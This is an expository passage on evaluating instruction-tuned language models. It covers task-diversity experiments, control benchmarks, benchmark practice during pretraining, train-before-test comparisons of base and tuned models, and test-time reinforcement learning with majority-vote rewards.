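Experimenters can fully control what a model has practiced by inventing the tasks and training the model from scratch on nothing else. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) did this in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* with rules for rewriting strings of letters. Each instruction is a rule that replaces the first occurrence of one string with another. Given the rule "ab → xyz" and the input "cabdab", the correct output is "cxyzdab".

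One experiment trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on a million examples, varying the number of different rules, and tested them on 100,000 examples with new rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, despite seeing thousands of examples per rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more rules always learned to, even with only a handful of examples per rule. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules. Because the models had no other training data, neither leaked items nor earlier practice can explain the result.

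In OPT-IML's terms, a new rewriting rule is more like a new dataset than a new category, since every rule asks for the same operation. Another experiment with rewriting rules comes closer to testing a new category. The researchers trained models only on rules whose strings had repeated letters ("aaabbbccc"), repeated patterns ("abcabc") or mirrored patterns. Models trained on one of these structures scored zero on less structured rules, and combining repeated letters with repeated patterns did not help. Models trained on all three structures generalized to other rules, provided they had seen more than 500 rules. Both the number and the variety of instructions mattered, which the OPT-IML experiments on categories could not establish.

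This control makes the experiment less like real use, because string rewriting requires no knowledge of language or the world, which is most of what an instruction-tuned model inherits from its base model. The threshold of 400 rules therefore can't tell us how many real tasks a developer needs. Zhang and colleagues had to choose a harder task for Llama 2 7B, a pretrained model, because it had already learned simple replacement in pretraining. They asked it to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the new word with a shifted alphabet. More varied instructions helped again, but the full training data was no longer known.

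### Control benchmarks

A control benchmark tests whether a gain on one benchmark extends to another, without changing the training data. If tuning raises a model's scores on two different programming tests, the model has learned more than the quirks of a single benchmark. IFBench is a control benchmark for IFEval. Models scored much lower on its new constraints than on IFEval's, and IFBench's developers concluded that most of them had overfitted to IFEval.

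The flat TrueDetective result in the MuSR experiment is compatible with a modest gain in detective reasoning. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so these mysteries may have been too hard for any improvement at MuSR to show. Each score also had a standard error of 3.3 points, so if the two scores are treated as independent, a rise of less than about 9 points could not be distinguished from chance. The tuned Qwen3 did improve modestly on these mysteries.

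The control also has to measure the same ability as the benchmark it is compared with. HumanEval is a reasonable control for MBPP because both ask for short Python programs. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, so its flat score is little evidence about whether practice with ZebraLogic improved logical reasoning. When the control is as similar as HumanEval is to MBPP, data that contains practice for one test probably contains practice for the other, so the search of Olmo 3's data would have to cover the control as well.

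A gain on both tests doesn't show that the base model lacked the ability, because the base model might have gained as much from the same practice. Train-before-test checks this by giving both models that practice before scoring them.

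## When the pretrained-only model has practised the test too

The gain from instruction tuning is the tuned model's score minus the base model's, so it depends as much on the base model's training as on the tuned model's. Since OPT, many developers have deliberately added question-answering examples to pretraining. The resulting models are still considered base models, even though they have already been trained on the form of the test.

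### How practice gets into pretraining

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines *training on the test task* as any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training, even if no test item is involved. The paper collects several cases from developers' technical reports, most of them from late 2023 onward. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo put instruction data into pretraining. StableLM 2's developers reworded some pretraining datasets to look more like tasks such as question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their text mixtures by comparing how candidates affected benchmark scores.

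Olmo 3 is the best-documented case, because its developers published the data. These are the main ingredients of its 100-billion-token midtraining stage:

| Kind of data | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages and academic documents | 32.4% |
| Code | 20.0% |
| Generated mathematics | 19.2% |
| Generated questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Written-out reasoning | 8.3% |
| Instruction data (Flan and Tülu 3's tuning set) | 6.1% |

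Olmo 3 Base's training included about 6 billion tokens of instruction data, three times as many tokens as Iyer and colleagues used for the entire tuning of their 30-billion-parameter OPT-IML model.

Much of the other data also resembles tests. Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite posts and comments from academic parts of Reddit as multiple-choice questions, in seven formats. In a small trial, replacing half of the web text with these questions raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8. They also generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark. In a trial, training on worked solutions to these raised the model's MATH score by 13.2 points.

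Ettinger and colleagues also ran midtraining with and without the instruction data and written-out reasoning, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including both raised the base model's average from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, and every other category improved too. They present this as a benefit, but it also means that the base score already includes part of the effect of instruction data.

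The developers kept question-and-answer data out of the much longer first stage, partly because such data has an outsized effect on benchmark scores, which would have made it hard to compare other sources of text. Benchmarks still influenced that stage. The team trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures, measured them on a suite of benchmark tasks, and used the results to predict which mixture would do best. To guard against overfitting to the suite, they set aside four benchmarks, including MMLU Pro and BIG-Bench Hard.

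Developers can prepare a base model for a benchmark without adding any of its questions to the training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which selects ordinary web pages for their similarity to benchmark questions. The method computes embeddings for questions from the training sets of ten benchmarks and for 10 million web documents. It ranks the documents by similarity to each question and scores each document by its best rank. A small classifier learns to recognise the top tenth of these documents and then scores the whole collection, and the developer pretrains on the highest-scoring 10% of the tokens.

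The experimenters trained more than 500 models to compare BETR with other methods. Models trained on BETR's selection needed 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute to match the accuracy of models trained on the strongest existing selections. Among models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from one web collection, the one trained on BETR's selection averaged 66.5 over the ten benchmarks, compared with 64.8 for the best existing selection and 63.3 for unfiltered text.

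Leaked test items can't explain much of this. In smaller runs, removing documents that overlapped with the test sets lowered the average only from 62.5 to 62.3. Even the top-ranked documents had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to the nearest benchmark question, so they were mostly related text rather than copies.

On 39 other benchmarks, however, the model trained for the ten benchmarks fell behind the existing selection, scoring 44.2 against 46.3. Choosing text for a single benchmark had a stronger effect. Text chosen for HellaSwag gave a score of 61.5 on HellaSwag but 28.7 on MMLU, close to chance, while text chosen for MMLU gave 53.0 on MMLU. The choice of web pages can therefore determine which tests a base model does well on before anyone tunes it.

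### Which way the measured gain moves

Suppose that full practice with a kind of test is worth $F$ points, and that a base model has already had a share $s$ of the benefit in pretraining. If tuning supplies the rest, the measured gain is

$$G = a + (1 - s)F$$

where $a$ is everything else that tuning adds. With $a = 4$ and $F = 10$, a base model without any practice gains 14 points. One that got 80% of the benefit in pretraining gains 6, even if the developer tunes both with the same data and they end up equally good. Practice in pretraining therefore makes instruction tuning look less useful than it would be for an unpractised model.

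The bias can also go the other way and make the gain from tuning look too large. Someone who compares a new tuned model with an old base model credits tuning with the effect of practice that the new model got in pretraining. The effect of practice may also stay hidden until the model is tuned, as it did with leaked test items in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment.

If the tuning data contains no practice for the test, earlier practice raises both models' scores, and the benefit roughly cancels when the scores are compared. But because of that earlier practice, the test isn't a new kind of task for either model. For example, the Flan collection includes entailment, so withholding entailment from Olmo 3's later tuning wouldn't guarantee that the model had never practised it.

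Practice during pretraining may also explain the near-tie that İrsoy and colleagues found between recent base models and their tuned versions. The solved examples in the prompts probably helped the base models, but some of these models had probably also practised more than OPT. Nobody can separate the two explanations without knowing what was in the pretraining data, and most developers don't publish it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to remove the difference in practice instead of measuring it.

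### Fifty-six base models at equal compute

They tested 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K. They asked whether models trained after November 2023 scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. They estimated pretraining compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used nearly as much compute as Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion.

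To compare the two groups, they fitted this regression:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

- $A$ is the model's accuracy, and $C$ its pretraining compute.
- $r$ is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU.
- $c_e$ is the point, on the logarithmic scale, where accuracy starts to rise above guessing.
- $\alpha$ is how fast accuracy rises with compute after that point.
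- $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones.
- $\theta$ is the average lead of the newer models at equal compute.
- $\varepsilon$ is random noise.

At equal compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU (estimated $\theta = 0.073$) and about 19 points higher on GSM8K (estimated $\theta = 0.191$).

The researchers then gave every model the same practice before testing it again, a procedure later work calls *train-before-test*. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 worked mathematics problems. Each model went through the data three times. Afterwards both gaps had shrunk to about half a point, and neither was statistically significant. On MMLU, the remaining gap favoured the older models.

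The gaps closed because the older models improved far more. Many of them had scored near chance on the original test and gained ten points or more, while the newer models gained little, as one would expect if they had already had most of this practice.

The result doesn't depend on dividing the models at one particular date. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar gaps, which shrank to 1.4 points or less after training. When the models were divided by language instead, those trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and these gaps also nearly disappeared after training.

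The remaining difference is not statistically significant, but it may not be exactly zero. A second regression in the paper's appendix estimates it at 0.0 points on GSM8K with a standard error of 3.2, so a real difference of up to about six points in either direction would fit the data. The MMLU estimate is more precise, at −0.4 with a standard error of 0.9.

### Recreating the gap

Newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides practice. To test whether practice alone could produce such a gap, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of the larger older models on the same task data, making one pass through it. The copies then outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. When both groups received further training, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

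A classifier trained to tell older models from newer ones using only compute and accuracy was right 64.6% of the time with MMLU scores and 73.9% with GSM8K scores. After the older models had practised on 64,000 examples, it was right about 52% of the time on both, barely better than chance.

This experiment shows that practice alone can produce the gap, and that equal training can remove an advantage whose cause is known. It doesn't prove that the newer models got their lead in the same way, since better data of some other kind might produce a similar pattern.

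### Changing only the form of the question

A further check comes closer to showing what the newer models had learned. Testers usually score the science questions of ARC Challenge and the story endings of HellaSwag by rank classification of the full answers, without listing the options in the prompt. MMLU's prompts list four lettered options and ask for a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put ARC and HellaSwag into MMLU's form, and MMLU into the other:

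| Test | Gap with options unlisted | Gap with lettered options | Lettered options, after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

Each number is the gap between newer and older models in percentage points, at equal compute. The gaps are not statistically significant when the options are unlisted. The questions in each row are the same throughout, so the newer models' lead on all three tests depends on the lettered format. At equal compute, the newer models are better at choosing a letter but don't seem to know more about science or everyday life.

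The training set used for ARC and HellaSwag was assembled for MMLU, so it matched their new form more closely than their content. This result is therefore the study's clearest evidence of *task familiarity*, the part of a score that comes from practising the form of the test.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also take the result as evidence that memorised test items are not the main cause of the lead on MMLU, because a model that had memorised the answers should do well with either kind of prompt. The argument is good but not conclusive, since the benefit of a leak can depend on its format, as the leak of GSM8K into Olmo 3's data suggests.

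GSM8K has no equivalent check, and the interpretation is less clear. A model that improves by 20 points after training on 600,000 worked problems may have learned some mathematics, not just how to lay out an answer. The study shows that this practice can replace whatever gives newer models their lead, but it doesn't show that the practice only makes a model more familiar with the test.

### Tuned models and harder tests

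An appendix repeats the comparison with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. The newer ones led the older ones by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K. After equal training, the gaps shrank to 0.1 and 2.7 points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the initial gap was so large because developers of early chat models, such as Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, aimed to please users in conversation, while later developers also tuned for benchmark scores.

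This appendix compares newer tuned models with older tuned models. It shows that instruction tuning doesn't automatically remove differences in how much models have practised the test, so two tuned models can be as hard to compare as two base models. Because it doesn't compare tuned models with their own base models, it doesn't show how much tuning itself added.

The method worked less well on some harder benchmarks, for which the researchers reused the same training data:

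| Benchmark | Gap before equal training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The last two gaps remained statistically significant. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while the training questions mostly had four, so the models had little practice at choosing the letters after D. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro down to four options, equal training reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. Poorly matched practice therefore explains some of the remaining gaps. The rest could still reflect a real advantage of newer models on hard problems.

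Before-and-after comparisons like these rest on the assumption that equal extra training makes models equally practised. As the paper acknowledges, this holds only if the benefit of practice levels off and the training is long enough to reach that point. Otherwise, a model that starts ahead stays ahead. Older models caught up on MMLU and GSM8K, which is some evidence that the benefit had levelled off on those tests.

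### Base and tuned models in one ranking

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method much more widely in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They used 61 base and tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training set, which produced 1,464 trained models.

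Their question was whether different benchmarks put the models in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's $\tau$. For two rankings without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of models in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs of models}}$$

so $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when the rankings agree on half of the pairs. Without the extra training, the average across benchmarks was 0.52. With it, the average was 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. In terms of pairs of models, two benchmarks typically agreed on about 76% of them before training and 88% after.

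NQ-Open is a set of factual questions that models answer in their own words. Before the models received the same training, the base model Gemma 2 9B ranked first on it and its tuned version 17th, while the base model Qwen2.5 14B ranked second and its tuned version 24th. After that training, the two Gemma models ranked first and second, and the two Qwen models third and fourth. The chart reorders statistically tied models, so small differences in rank mean little. But equal training removed large gaps that favoured the base models, so it does not always disadvantage tuned models.

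For base models, perplexity on new web text before the extra training predicted benchmark rankings afterwards well, with an average $\tau$ of 0.78. For tuned models, the average was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues explain that instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making models worse at predicting general text. This fits the tuned Gemma models' lower scores on Urdu grammar.

After training, a single number per model accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70% before. That number rose with pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as the model's potential, and attribute the remaining variation before training largely to unequal practice.

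Agreement between benchmarks is useful, but it doesn't make the rankings correct. If one model is better at medicine and another at mathematics, accurate rankings for the two subjects should disagree. Training each model on thousands of examples from each subject could erase such differences, and agreement would rise because information had been lost. The correlation with perplexity before training is evidence against the most worrying version of this objection, that the extra training creates the agreement artificially. It doesn't show that any differences the training erased were unimportant.

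### Practising on the test questions themselves

Train-before-test needs a training set, and for many tests no suitable one exists. AIME has no official training set, and the one for MMLU consists largely of reading comprehension, although the test is mostly about knowledge. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) replaces the training set with reinforcement learning on the test questions, using almost none of the answers.

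The method has two stages. In the first, the model practises on one question with a known answer. It writes 32 attempts, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes those more likely. The model learns from this to give its answers in a usable form.

In the second stage, the model practises on the test questions without their answers. It again writes 32 attempts at each question, and the program treats the most common answer as correct. For example, if 14 attempts give 42, 10 give 40 and the rest give other numbers, the program rewards the 14 that gave 42, whether or not 42 is right. This improves the model if its most common answer is right more often than a typical attempt.

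The vote can also fail badly. Wang and Heckel trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a set of clinical cases using only the second stage. The model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses because unanimous answers always earn the reward. Its accuracy was 25%. Starting with the single solved example prevented this collapse.

They then applied both stages to base models from the Qwen2.5-Math family and to versions that other groups had tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the original papers, the tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After the two stages, that advantage almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the tuned ones. The pattern was similar for the 1.5-billion-parameter models and across four mathematics tests.

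The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models were an exception and kept a consistent lead. DeepSeek had tuned them on solutions written by a much stronger model. Wang and Heckel suggest that this kind of tuning can produce lasting improvements in reasoning, beyond familiarity with the task. The exception also shows that the two stages don't make all models equal regardless of ability.

Results for a small Llama model show where the change comes from:

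| MATH500 | Original report | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| Tuned version (Oat-Zero) | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Gap | 49.4 | 5.8 |

The gap closed mostly because the base model's score rose by 40 points, though the tuned model's score also fell by 3.7. The base model's initial score of 0.6 is more likely to reflect a failure to answer in the expected form than its mathematical ability. The scores in the first column come from other researchers, who may have used different prompts and length limits, so testing all the models in Wang and Heckel's own setup before training would give a cleaner estimate of how much the two stages changed the scores.

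### Whether the models just learned the test

Training on test questions, even without the answers, could give a model an unfair advantage. To check this, Wang and Heckel split MATH500 at random into two halves of 250 questions, trained 11 models on one half, and tested them on both. Scores were only slightly lower on the half not used for training, so the models had not just settled on answers to particular questions.

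Both halves come from the same benchmark, though, so this is the supervised setting. As with MuSR, equal scores on the two halves rule out one kind of overfitting but can't show that a model improved at mathematics beyond problems like these.

It also can't rule out leaked items if both halves leaked. Ettinger and colleagues warn that when midtraining data contains the evaluation, reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards can raise scores as much as correct rewards do. Qwen's pretraining data isn't public, so the two stages might partly be bringing out stored answers. The Llama results make this less likely as a general explanation, but they cover only one base model and two tests.

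### What equal training measures

Most people who use a model don't train it first, so a tuned model's ease of use is a real benefit to them, even if a few hours of training would let its base model match it. Zhang and colleagues accept this and present train-before-test as a way to supplement direct tests by measuring what a model can reach after adaptation. The measure is most useful to someone choosing a model to train further.

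Train-before-test gives every model practice at the task, so it can't show how well a tuned model does on a task it hasn't practised, which is what instruction tuning is meant to improve. If a tuned model still leads, it has some advantage that the extra training couldn't supply, but a tie doesn't show that tuning failed to help with new tasks.

The choice of training data can also matter. Wang and Heckel trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. A developer could choose the dataset that makes a favoured model look best. Even a comparison that trains every model on the same data can favour models whose earlier training fits that data.

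Scores from Wang and Heckel's alternative varied by less than a point when they changed the single solved example. Comparing this with the variation between datasets favours their method, because swapping one question for another from the same benchmark is a much smaller change. Other settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, could also affect scores. In their test with a small model on GSM8K, the method took 6.6 times as long as a direct evaluation, while ordinary train-before-test took 32 times as long. The method isn't suited to programming tasks, where agreement between attempts is a poor sign that a program works.

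The hardest objection to answer is that equal training may erase a real benefit of tuning. Let $B_0$ and $T_0$ be the scores of the base and tuned models before the extra training, and $B_1$ and $T_1$ their scores after it. The part of the gain that disappears is

$$(T_0 - B_0) - (T_1 - B_1) = (B_1 - B_0) - (T_1 - T_0)$$

which is how much more the base model gained from the extra training than the tuned model did. The base model may have gained more because it had to learn the form of the test. It may also have learned skills that the tuned model already had. The calculation treats both in the same way. If one student has taken a course and another takes it just before the exam, equal marks don't show that the course was useless.

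Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as misconduct. They compare it to athletes training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers didn't ban and which later became normal. They propose giving every model the same preparation instead of trying to detect or forbid it. This is a reasonable way to treat developers fairly, but it leaves open how much of the advantage came from ability.

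Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains from tuning come from familiarity with the test and not from better reasoning. Their results support a more limited conclusion, that brief practice with one known answer can produce most of the gain that these tuning methods gave on these tests. The practice is reinforcement learning on mathematics, the same general method that produced several of the tuned models, so it may have taught the base model some of the same skills.

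In their comparison of the two stages on MATH500, the single solved example improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the second stage alone improved it more, and using both was best. If the base model had needed only to learn how to present an answer, one example might have been enough. The extra improvement could come from more consistent answers, familiarity with this kind of problem, or better mathematics. Testing the same models, without further training, on a different but equally difficult mathematics benchmark would help to distinguish these explanations.
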